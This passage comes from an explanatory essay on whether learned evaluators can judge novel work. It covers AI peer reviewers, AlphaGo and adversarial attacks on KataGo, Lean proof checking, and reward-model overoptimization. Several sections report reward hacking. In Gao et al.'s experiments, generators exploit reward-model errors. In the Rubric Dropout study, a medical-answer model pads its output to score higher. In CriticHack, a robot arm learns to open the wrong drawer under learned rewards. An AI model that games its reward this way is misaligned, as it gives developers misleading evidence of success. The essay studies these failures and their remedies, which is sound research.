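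The rules may have helped the AI reviewers by limiting them to five criticisms per paper, which left less room for minor complaints. The average human review contained almost nine. The AI reviewers were also told to support each point with quotations, which would raise their scores for evidence. But they raised real problems that people had missed, and about a quarter of their criticisms resembled nothing in the human reviews.

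In one case, an AI reviewer read the code behind a chemistry paper and found that a central calculation could fail as the program accumulated similar examples. Other people can check such a claim by running the code, without deciding whether the research question was worth asking, so the study doesn't show that AI reviewers can recognize valuable ideas. All 82 papers in the study had also been published, so the reviewers never had to separate work worth publishing from work that wasn't.

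Two AI reviewers also raised similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Kim and colleagues warn that a panel of AI reviewers would probably reduce the variety of perspectives.

A judge may also favour its own outputs, as GPT-4 did when it compared chatbot answers. Bhushan and colleagues checked their GPT-5 judge against another model's ratings and found no such bias. But their judge rated how much an approach had changed, and a model might rate that without bias while still overrating the quality of its own work. A developer who uses one model both to propose ideas and to choose among them should at least test for this bias.

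### Training judges on what happened later

If first impressions are misleading, a developer could train a judge on results instead. Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the outcomes of past experiments to predict whether an idea will work before anyone tries it. Schopf and Färber mention a dataset for a similar task, predicting which of two ideas will perform better on a given benchmark. Tong and colleagues' judge also learned from a later outcome, citations.

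Outcomes are better evidence than opinions of whether a method works, but most of them come from ideas that somebody chose to pursue. If reviewers approve 100 of 1,000 proposals and researchers carry out only those, a judge trained on the results could learn which kinds of approved proposal tend to fail. It would learn nothing directly about the other 900, so if the reviewers had wrongly rejected a whole type of idea, the training data wouldn't show it. Published results are even more selective, because researchers often don't publish failed experiments.

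To correct this, someone would have to carry out some ideas regardless of how promising they looked. Si and colleagues assigned their ideas at random, but each idea took about 100 hours, so testing 1,000 that way would take about 100,000 hours of skilled work. They hope that AI agents will eventually run such experiments, which would make it much easier to find out which unpromising-looking ideas are good. That would work best in fields like machine learning, where experiments mostly consist of writing and running code.

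## Games and mathematics, where some value can be checked

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules determine who has won, however strange the moves were, and anyone can count the score at the end. An evaluator of Go positions can therefore learn from actual results instead of opinions, and its mistakes eventually show up as lost games.

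### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. It combined two neural networks with search.

The *policy network* gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, and it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time.

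The *value network* is a learned evaluator that estimates who will win from a given position, but its training labels came from the results of games. DeepMind first trained it on human games, and it largely memorized them. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Positions from one game differ by only a few stones and all share one result, so there were far fewer independent examples than positions. DeepMind then had the program play itself and took one position from each of 30 million games. After training on these positions, the network's error was almost the same on the training games (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

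The search runs many simulated continuations from the current position. At each step, a simulation takes the move with the highest value of

average result + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

The average result runs from −1 (always lost) to 1 (always won). P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that tried this move, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a fast game played from there to the end, and uses this to update the average results of the moves that led there. After all the simulations, it plays the move it tried most often.

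The formula shows how the search can get past human habits. Suppose c is 5 and the search has run 100,000 simulations. One move has a probability of 0.4 and has been tried 60,000 times, with an average result of 0.1 (a 55% chance of winning), so its total is about 0.11. Another move has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and has not been tried. Its average starts at 0, but its second term is 5 × 0.0001 × 316, or about 0.16. That total is higher, so the program tries the move, and keeps trying it if the results are good. After only 10,000 simulations, the second term would have been 0.05, and the program would not yet have tried the move.

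### Move 37 and move 78

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's move 37 placed a black stone diagonally next to a white one, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long avoided this because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. Commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. David Silver, who led the project, reported that the policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo still chose it after searching ahead, and won the game.

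A single win can't prove that a particular move was good. But the policy network had learned to predict human moves, while the rest of the system had learned which moves lead to wins, and the two rated this move differently. An evaluator trained on expert opinion would probably have rated it much as the policy network did.

In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre. The policy network had reportedly also given this move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the search had probably explored it little. AlphaGo replied badly and lost the game. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, its estimated chance of winning was still about 70% after the reply and collapsed only around move 87. Players who analysed the game later found replies that would have beaten the wedge, so the move succeeded because AlphaGo misjudged it.

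Both moves were new and surprising to people, but AlphaGo apparently evaluated one correctly and the other incorrectly. The probability that a human would play a move was therefore a poor guide to whether AlphaGo could evaluate it correctly.

### What self-play does to premise 1

According to premise 1, novel outputs lie outside the evaluator's training distribution. With self-play, however, an output can be new to people without being new to the evaluator. AlphaGo's value network had learned from millions of games that no human played, and positions like the one after move 37 may well have resembled positions in those games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

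A learned evaluator can judge new Go positions because the rules of Go both generate huge numbers of them and determine a winner for each. A language model can also write millions of stories unlike any in its training data, but no rule determines which of them are good. If another model labels the stories, the evaluator learns that model's judgments, including its mistakes.

Evaluators trained by self-play can also misjudge some positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained purely to beat KataGo, a strong open-source Go program that learned by self-play. The most effective attack lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late. The attack worked even when KataGo ran up to 10 million simulations per move, so extensive search did not make up for the misjudged positions.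 One of the researchers learned to use the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether that was enough. A retrained attacker won 65% of games against the version from December 2023. After the developer added more positions, another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, at 65,536 simulations per move. These win rates were lower than those of the first attack, so the training made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it.

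People handle all these positions easily. The positions seem to have been rare in KataGo's training because neither side of a self-play game had a reason to steer towards them. Self-play gave KataGo much wider experience than any human has, but mainly of positions that arise when both sides play like KataGo. Outside that range, premises 1 and 2 both held. The researchers could tell because KataGo lost the games. If a learned evaluator of poetry had a blind spot this large, nobody could find it by counting points.

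### Chess puzzles that an engine rewards

In a chess puzzle, the player has to find the winning move in a position. A good puzzle needs a sound solution, which a chess engine can check very reliably. It should also be surprising and beautiful, which no rule defines. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) tried to use an engine to assess both soundness and these less defined qualities.

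They trained a model on puzzles from the website Lichess, then improved it by reinforcement learning. A position earned a reward of 1 if it passed tests of uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness. The uniqueness test required the best move's chance of winning to exceed the second-best move's by at least 0.5. The counter-intuitiveness score depended mostly on how deep the engine Stockfish had to search before it settled on the solution, with a small deduction for capturing pieces. Other legal positions earned 0, and illegal ones −2.

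Feng and colleagues chose the weights in the counter-intuitiveness score using 84 positions that people had labelled as counter-intuitive or not. They then measured how well the score ranked 41 others. Its average precision was 0.74, compared with about 0.55 for a random order and 1 for a ranking that puts all the counter-intuitive positions first. The score was therefore a small learned evaluator with moderate accuracy, while the test for soundness was close to a real check.

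The training raised the share of generated positions that passed both tests from 0.22% to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles. It also revealed flaws in the weaker test. Early versions produced the same high-scoring puzzle over and over, or added extra queens and knights. Some positions let the defender give pointless checks, which made the engine take longer to find the solution without making it more interesting. Feng and colleagues had to add rules on variety and the number of pieces.

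Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. The booklet in the table is a selection of generated puzzles. Experienced players chose the candidates for it from the top 50 after automatic filtering and ranking.

| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
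| Generated, chosen by the reward | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Generated, booklet | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

The reward clearly helped, since the puzzles selected with it beat the Lichess puzzles the model had learned from. But they fell short of the book puzzles, which only the booklet matched. Human selection probably explains much of the difference between the last two rows, although the booklet also drew on several generation methods. With only ten puzzles per source, the booklet's small lead over the books in creativity means little.

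Three well-known experts also reviewed the booklet and praised its creativity. In its first puzzle, White leaves both rooks undefended, loses one, and then plays a quiet queen move that gives up the other. Two of the reviewers, Amatzia Avni and Jonathan Levitt, had written books from which Feng and colleagues took their idea of creativity and some of their examples. Their approval is good evidence that the puzzles met an existing standard, but weaker evidence that the method could recognize a kind of beauty those books don't describe.

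### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has a stricter check than a chess engine. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step of a proof follows from fixed rules. The kernel wasn't trained on examples, so it can check a proof however unusual it is. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the Lean community could check it without first judging whether its ideas were promising.

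Kernels can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very good at finding them, and that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of these, con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how the community used it on the Riemann proof. Several kernels probably protect against errors better than several reward models do. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to affect another with different code or a different compiler, whereas reward models trained on the same preferences often share their mistakes.

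Even when a proof has been checked, the formal statement it proves may not be the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone could write this in Lean for all natural numbers, and Lean would accept the statement as well formed. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No proof of it would pass, and the author would soon notice. A statement that is accidentally trivial is more dangerous, because it has a valid proof.

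A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, which can be a lot of work. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, and thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works.

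In OpenAI's release of October 2026, 290 results came with Lean code. Xena found about 38 whose code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture.

### Solving problems and understanding them

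That release contained 722 papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. They consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

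These achievements don't show that a model can tell which mathematics is worth doing, because mathematicians had already made much of that judgement by posing the open problems and continuing to care about the answers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* relies on the same judgement when it describes an earlier set of problems as being of substantial interest to mathematicians. A system that invents its own theorems can't start from problems that mathematicians already value.

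Even a solution to a famous problem may have less value than people expect. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) presents a declaration, signed by Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists, that calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, and mathematicians then spent years simplifying the ideas and connecting them to others. If a machine can produce the solution directly, there may be a correct proof before anyone has gained the insight. The signatories also fear that mass-produced solutions will leave no time for this later work.

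In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Frank Calegari (2026) says that AI is capable of groundbreaking work. He finds tremendous ideas in the October papers but thinks they are atrociously written. He adds that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a large set of linked conjectures about numbers and symmetry, would still not mean that anyone had "solved number theory".

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the declaration. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already more than any one person could absorb, and a community of mathematicians can work through an AI proof the way it worked through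 that one. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the signatories about AI companies but says that the mathematical community hasn't put understanding first either.

Nguyen may well be right that understanding can follow later, but neither side has a test for understanding like the one Lean provides for correctness. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", and someone would have to judge how good each one was.

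### Predicting which theorems matter

A learned evaluator might supply some of the judgement that a proof checker can't. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested this on Mathlib, Lean's main library of theorems. He looked for signs that mathematicians had singled a theorem out: its file listed it as a main result, it appeared on a curated list such as "100 theorems", or its description gave it a name.

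Gangloff then tried to predict these choices from features such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof, and the number of layers of earlier results the theorem builds on. He compared the features with an AI judge, a 2024 Qwen model that rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. The figures below give the chance that a method ranks a singled-out theorem above another from the same subfield, so guessing would score 0.5.

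| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| All features known once the proof exists | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| AI judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Those features and the judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

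Adding later use to the other features didn't improve the predictions. The qualities mathematicians single out are therefore largely visible as soon as someone proves the theorem, which is when an automated search has to evaluate it. Standards also varied fairly little. A single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power for all three kinds of choice, and giving each subfield its own weights didn't help.

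The weights gave higher scores to theorems whose proofs were long relative to their statements, which drew on deep chains of earlier results from several subfields, and which were some distance from existing theorems. They gave lower scores to statements to which a general language model assigned low probability. Mathematicians' choices in this library thus seem to favour new content in fairly predictable language, and an evaluator trained on those choices could learn both preferences.

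Mathlib consists mostly of established mathematics, so Gangloff also used research papers. An AI judge scored 0.669 at picking out the results that authors mentioned in their introductions. It did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones, so it wasn't just remembering famous results. It did worse at predicting which results later papers would cite, scoring 0.591. Predictions based on which results the authors emphasized and whether they called them theorems or lemmas scored 0.625.

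The methods did much worse on definitions. At picking out a file's main definitions, the judge scored 0.549, barely better than guessing, and the features scored 0.609. Later use scored 0.677. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. This seriously limits how well evaluators can judge transformational work, because a new area of mathematics often starts with new definitions. An evaluator can fail here even if nobody's standards have changed, because the evidence that a definition is useful doesn't exist yet.

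In another test, which required finer distinctions, a language model wrote duller variants of 1,467 singled-out theorems, for example by weakening them or restricting them to a special case. After the trivial variants were removed, the features ranked the real theorem first in 62% of groups, but mostly because the surrounding text had been written to lead up to it. Without that clue, the figure was 33%, compared with 21% for guessing. An automated search must make this kind of choice constantly, because any theorem has many close variants and most aren't worth stating.

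Newer judges might do better than the 2024 models in this study. The labels are also imperfect, since mathematicians sometimes single out a theorem because it is useful for teaching. Still, the results suggest that a learned evaluator can learn a good part of a field's taste in theorems but much less of its taste in concepts.

### What judgement still has to do

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. A Go player's only aim is to win, so checking who won shows whether the player achieved it. A proof checker tests only whether a theorem is true. Similarly, carrying out a research idea can show that a method works but not that the question mattered.

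Where value can be checked, the check limits the harm from an evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a learned evaluator guides a search for a proof. The search may waste time on a hopeless approach that the evaluator overrates, or miss a proof because the evaluator underrates a good approach, but the kernel will reject any false proof. Premise 2 is therefore a much smaller problem where a check exists, even if the scores for unfamiliar approaches are poor.

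Nothing catches an evaluator's mistakes about which theorems are interesting. If a system proves 10,000 correct theorems, of which 100 are interesting, the kernel passes all of them. Suppose an evaluator recognizes 80% of the interesting theorems and wrongly approves 20% of the others, which corresponds to a score of 0.8 on Gangloff's measure. It keeps 80 interesting theorems and 1,980 uninteresting ones. About 4% of the theorems it keeps are interesting, four times the proportion in a random selection, but a mathematician would still have to read about 26 theorems to find each interesting one.

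## What optimization does to an evaluator's errors

Premise 4 is that optimization selects for an evaluator's errors. The harm this does to a search for new work depends on how much larger those errors are for novel outputs than for familiar ones.

Suppose a generator produces 500 familiar outputs and 500 novel ones, and the true values of both kinds average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's score is the true value plus a random error that averages 0. The error's standard deviation is 0.5 for familiar outputs and 2 for novel ones, as premise 2 would suggest. Scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.1 for familiar outputs and 2.2 for novel ones. About 2 familiar outputs and 45 novel ones score above 3.

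Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how good such outputs really are. When true values and errors are independent, normally distributed and average zero,

expected true value = score × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error).

An output that scores exactly 3 has an expected true value of 2.4 (3 × 1/1.25) if it is familiar and 0.6 (3 × 1/5) if it is novel. A developer who looked only at the top scores would conclude that novel work was much better than familiar work, although the two are equally good.

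Among familiar outputs alone or novel outputs alone, a higher score still means a higher expected value, but this may not hold when the two are mixed. Outputs that score 2 have an expected true value of 0.85, and about 38% of them are familiar. Outputs that score 4 have an expected true value of 0.84, and fewer than 2% of them are familiar.

### When familiarity bias wins

Familiarity bias has the opposite effect. Suppose the evaluator also takes 1 point off every novel output. If the developer keeps everything that scores above 0.5, about 164 familiar and 126 novel outputs get through, because the bias outweighs the effect of the larger errors on novel outputs. If the developer keeps only scores above 3, about 2 familiar and 18 novel outputs get through, because the effect of the larger errors outweighs the bias.

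With these numbers, the two effects balance when the cutoff equals the penalty. If the errors were no larger for novel outputs than for familiar ones, the bias would leave novel outputs underrepresented at every cutoff. Using the same evaluator can therefore exclude too many novel outputs when an editor discards only the weakest drafts, and select too many overrated ones when a search keeps only the highest scores. Even with the penalty, a novel output that scores 3 has an expected true value of only 0.8.

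Real errors are also less random than this. If a reward model overrates one kind of output, reinforcement learning can produce that kind again and again.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a developer optimizes harder for a score. In place of people, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the reference score and label 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then used the smaller models' scores to optimize a language model, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning.

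With both methods, the reference score typically rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found formulas for the reference score R, counted from its starting value:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here d measures how far optimization has moved the generator. It is the square root of the KL divergence between the new and original generators. This divergence is the average amount by which the new generator's log-probabilities for its own outputs exceed the original generator's. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly errors cancel that improvement.

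For best-of-n, R peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the highest-scoring of about 147 outputs. Generating more than that would make the chosen output worse on average.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data both gave better reference scores.

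Independent random errors can't explain the fall, because under the first formula a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the reward model's training distribution. If so, premise 4 depends on premise 2.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

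Newer models show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "well-organized", and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. Using the stronger judge throughout training would have been expensive because it cost 20 times as much.

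On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

A constant bias can't explain the divergence, because if the training judge had scored every answer 40 points too high, the two curves would be parallel. The stronger judge is also an AI model, and its errors could have changed as the answers did. But the answers do appear to have gotten worse. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

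### When success and a failure rise together

A falling reference score at least warns the developer. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, describe a case in which the obvious reference score, task success, kept improving. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from models that score camera images of each attempt. The simulator recorded which drawer had actually opened. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The changes, in percentage points, were as follows:

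| Reward during training | Success | Wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer, a learned reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The usual accuracy test would also have missed the problem. Given one success and one failure, Robometer would score the success higher 85% of the time. But only about one failure in six involved the wrong drawer. In most other failures, the robot achieved very little, so they were easy to mark down. If the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, Robometer would score the success higher only 54% of the time.

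The mathematics of reinforcement learning explains why both outcomes grew. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible generator multiplies each output's original probability by

e^(reward/β),

where β is now the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Under light optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for everything it competes with. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. If every attempt of a given type earned that type's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to about 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to about 23%. Both would replace attempts in which little happened.

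Under strong optimization, what matters is which outcome gets the very highest scores. In some runs, wrong-drawer attempts did, and task success eventually fell.

This suggests a check that a developer can run before training. Luo, Xu and colleagues had the untrained robot make a few hundred attempts, labelled them, and compared the average rewards of the different outcomes. In all nine of their studies, the check correctly predicted whether the specific failure would become more common, though they made two of the predictions after training. In a stacking task, the check predicted an increase for one placement of the blocks, and the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%. It predicted no increase for the two other placements, and that share fell to zero.

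They also repaired the reward. After each attempt, they put the objects not mentioned in the instruction back in their starting positions in the simulator, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score the new images. Wrong-drawer attempts then rose by only 1.9 points, and success rose by 14.1.

A search for new research ideas could fail in a similar way. If most ideas are dull, and an evaluator gives high scores to original ideas and to hollow ones that sound original, optimization will produce more of both. The developer would see more good ideas and might think the search was working. Detecting this failure requires someone to label the hollow ideas first, and nobody has a test for hollowness comparable to a simulator's test for which drawer is open.

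### High ranking accuracy in a failing generator

Some methods train the generator itself to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. Held-out accuracy is the share of new pairs for which it does this. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared this accuracy with the quality of the generator's own answers across 17 training runs of Llama-2. Two outside reward models compared each trained generator's answers to 300 new prompts with the original model's answers. Runs that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to produce answers that won less often, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79.

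Ranking accuracy depends only on the difference between the probabilities of two answers. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers start with average log-probabilities per token of −2 and −3, and training moves them to −20 and −25. The ranking is still right and the margin is larger, but both answers have become almost impossible to produce, and the probability they lost has gone to other text. In one run on ranked responses about driving, the generator put the best of four responses first in 99.5% of new lists, but almost everything it wrote degenerated into repeating the fragment "textt".

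The 17 runs used different training methods and settings, and generators that had broken down probably account for much of the correlation. The standard method, at its usual settings, produced answers that beat the original model's about two-thirds of the time. The finding also concerns a generator's own ranking, so it doesn't show that a more accurate separate reward model is a worse guide.

The outside judges favoured runs that left more probability on words that were likely under the original model. Broken text would explain much of that preference, but the judges may also have been biased towards familiar text.

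### Limits on drift

The most common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping the training early. The penalized generator stayed closer to the starting model, but at any given distance its reference score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Luo, Xu and colleagues likewise found that gentler optimization only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer attempts. In *iADD* (2026), a paper on training image generators, a similar penalty reduced exploitation of the reward, but the paper's own method balanced reward and variety better without the penalty.

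The loss of novelty follows from the formula with e^(reward/β). Suppose the starting model is 10,000 times more likely to write one poem than another. For the rarer poem to become equally common, its reward must be higher by β × log 10,000, or about 9.2β. If β is 0.5, that is 4.6 points, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that readers would prefer a poem with that lead 99 times in 100. A poem that has zero probability under the starting model will still have zero probability after optimization, whatever its reward.

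However, the penalty can preserve variety, which makes it seem more useful for novelty than it is. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that the penalty keeps some of the starting model's diversity. This helps if the starting model is already capable but can hinder learning if it is weak.

The effect also varies by task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared the penalty with replay, in which the model rehearses different correct solutions from earlier in training. The tests used small models trained on problems with checkable answers. On the PantryPlan task, a strong penalty scored 0.931 for variety, against 0.557 for replay, and was slightly better at solving the problems. On a mathematics task, the same penalty again kept more variety, but eight attempts included a correct answer 20.7% of the time,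 compared with 81.6% for replay.

Even the protection of variety is limited, because the usual KL penalty averages over what the trained generator still produces. If a generator starts out writing in two styles equally often and then drops one, the KL divergence is only log 2, about 0.69, which a modest gain in reward can outweigh. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) recommends averaging over the starting model's outputs instead, which would make the penalty infinite if the generator dropped a style completely. That would preserve both original styles, but it wouldn't encourage a third.

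### Changing the criteria at every step

Yang and colleagues tried to make errors harder to exploit by changing the score during training. Their method, rubric dropout, drops random criteria at each step and scores all answers to the same question on the remaining ones. An answer that scores well by satisfying one easy criterion then gets no reward for that criterion at many steps.

Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score that the stronger judge gave the largest model late in training, from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Peak scores barely changed on the medical questions and rose by about 2 points on the science ones, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly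 worse than dropping none.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further.

Rubric dropout seems to reduce variety less than ordinary training does. On the science questions, a measure of how unpredictable the generator's word choices were averaged 0.347 with dropout and 0.295 without it. But varied wording isn't the same as new ideas, and no subset of a rubric's criteria can reward a quality that the full rubric leaves out.

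According to Yang and colleagues' analysis, dropout adds the most noise to the rewards of answers whose advantage depends on one criterion. That discourages tricks that exploit a single criterion, but it could also discourage a new kind of work with one great strength. Kekulé's ring structure for benzene, for example, had little in its favour except that it explained the chemical evidence.

### Updating the reward model

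A developer can also retrain the reward model as the generator changes. If people label the generator's latest outputs, those outputs are no longer outside the training distribution. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this with small models, with a larger reward model supplying the labels instead of people.

In the first round, the reference score fell below zero once the generator had moved far enough, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at the same distances. The improvements faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every setup Wolf and colleagues tried. Training each new reward model on the labels from every round worked best.

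Restarting the generator from the original model each round was the most reliable choice, but it discarded whatever the generator had discovered and limited how far it could go. Continuing from the latest version kept both the discoveries and the damage, and a badly overoptimized generator usually didn't recover. When a search needs many steps to reach something new, restarting could still set it back more than continuing would.

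New labels are expensive, so other methods try to avoid collecting them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the old preference data, giving more weight to answers that the current generator is likely to produce. This kind of reweighting works when a form already in the data, such as haiku, becomes more common, but it fails when a form the data lacks, such as free verse, appears for the first time.

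*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates a small part of the reward model at every training step. The reward model receives the generator's internal states and learns from pairs of the answers it scored highest and lowest. On a chatbot benchmark that corrects for length, this raised the win rate by 2.9 to 6.1 points over the same training with a fixed reward model. The generator also moved further from its starting point, so the method appears to allow more exploration than a stricter drift penalty would. But the labels come from the reward model's own scores, so if it scores a bad answer of a new kind highest, the next update will reinforce that error.

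Fresh human labels would correct that mistake, but they correct overrating much better than underrating. Suppose a reward model scores one kind of poem 3 points too high and another 3 points too low. Training makes the first kind common, so people see many examples and rate them lower, and the next reward model learns from those ratings. The second kind disappears from the generator's output, so nobody labels it and the error persists through every round. As with rejected research proposals, a developer could find such errors only by testing some of the low-scoring poems too.

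## Open-ended search guided by a learned evaluator

An open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile outputs for as long as it runs, without a fixed goal. It collects many different outputs and keeps building on them, while ordinary optimization tends to end with one kind of output that scores well.

Many of these searches use a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts outputs into the cells of a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. This collection is the archive. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a version that evolves short stories about a spy and a politician. One of its grids has 20 cells that run from romance to horror, and each round has four steps:

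1. The program picks a story from the archive at random.
2. A language model writes a new story, with the old one among its examples.
3. Another language model scores the new story's quality and places it between romance and horror, which determines its cell.
4. The story enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the story already there.

Because the search compares stories only within a cell, a romance that scores 0.7 can stay in the archive even if a horror story scores 0.9. The search might later turn that romance into a horror story that scores 0.95. If it had kept only the top scorers, it would have discarded the romance before it could do so.

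The learned evaluator scores each story's quality and assigns it to a cell in the grid, and errors in these two tasks do different harm. If it greatly overrates a story, that story keeps its cell until another scores even higher, and the search keeps making variations of it. If it puts stories in the wrong cells, twenty similar stories can fill the grid and make the archive look varied.

### From rules of thumb to image classifiers

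AM, the mathematics program that Boden discussed, ran an open-ended search in the 1970s without a learned evaluator. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, gave it about a hundred basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 rules of thumb. Some rules proposed new concepts and others estimated how interesting a concept or task was, and AM worked on the most promising task. It reached the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes, along with a great many useless concepts. Its results got worse as it moved further from set theory, because the rules Lenat had written for sets worked poorly for numbers. Lenat concluded that AM was limited mainly because it could not find new rules of thumb for the fields it discovered.

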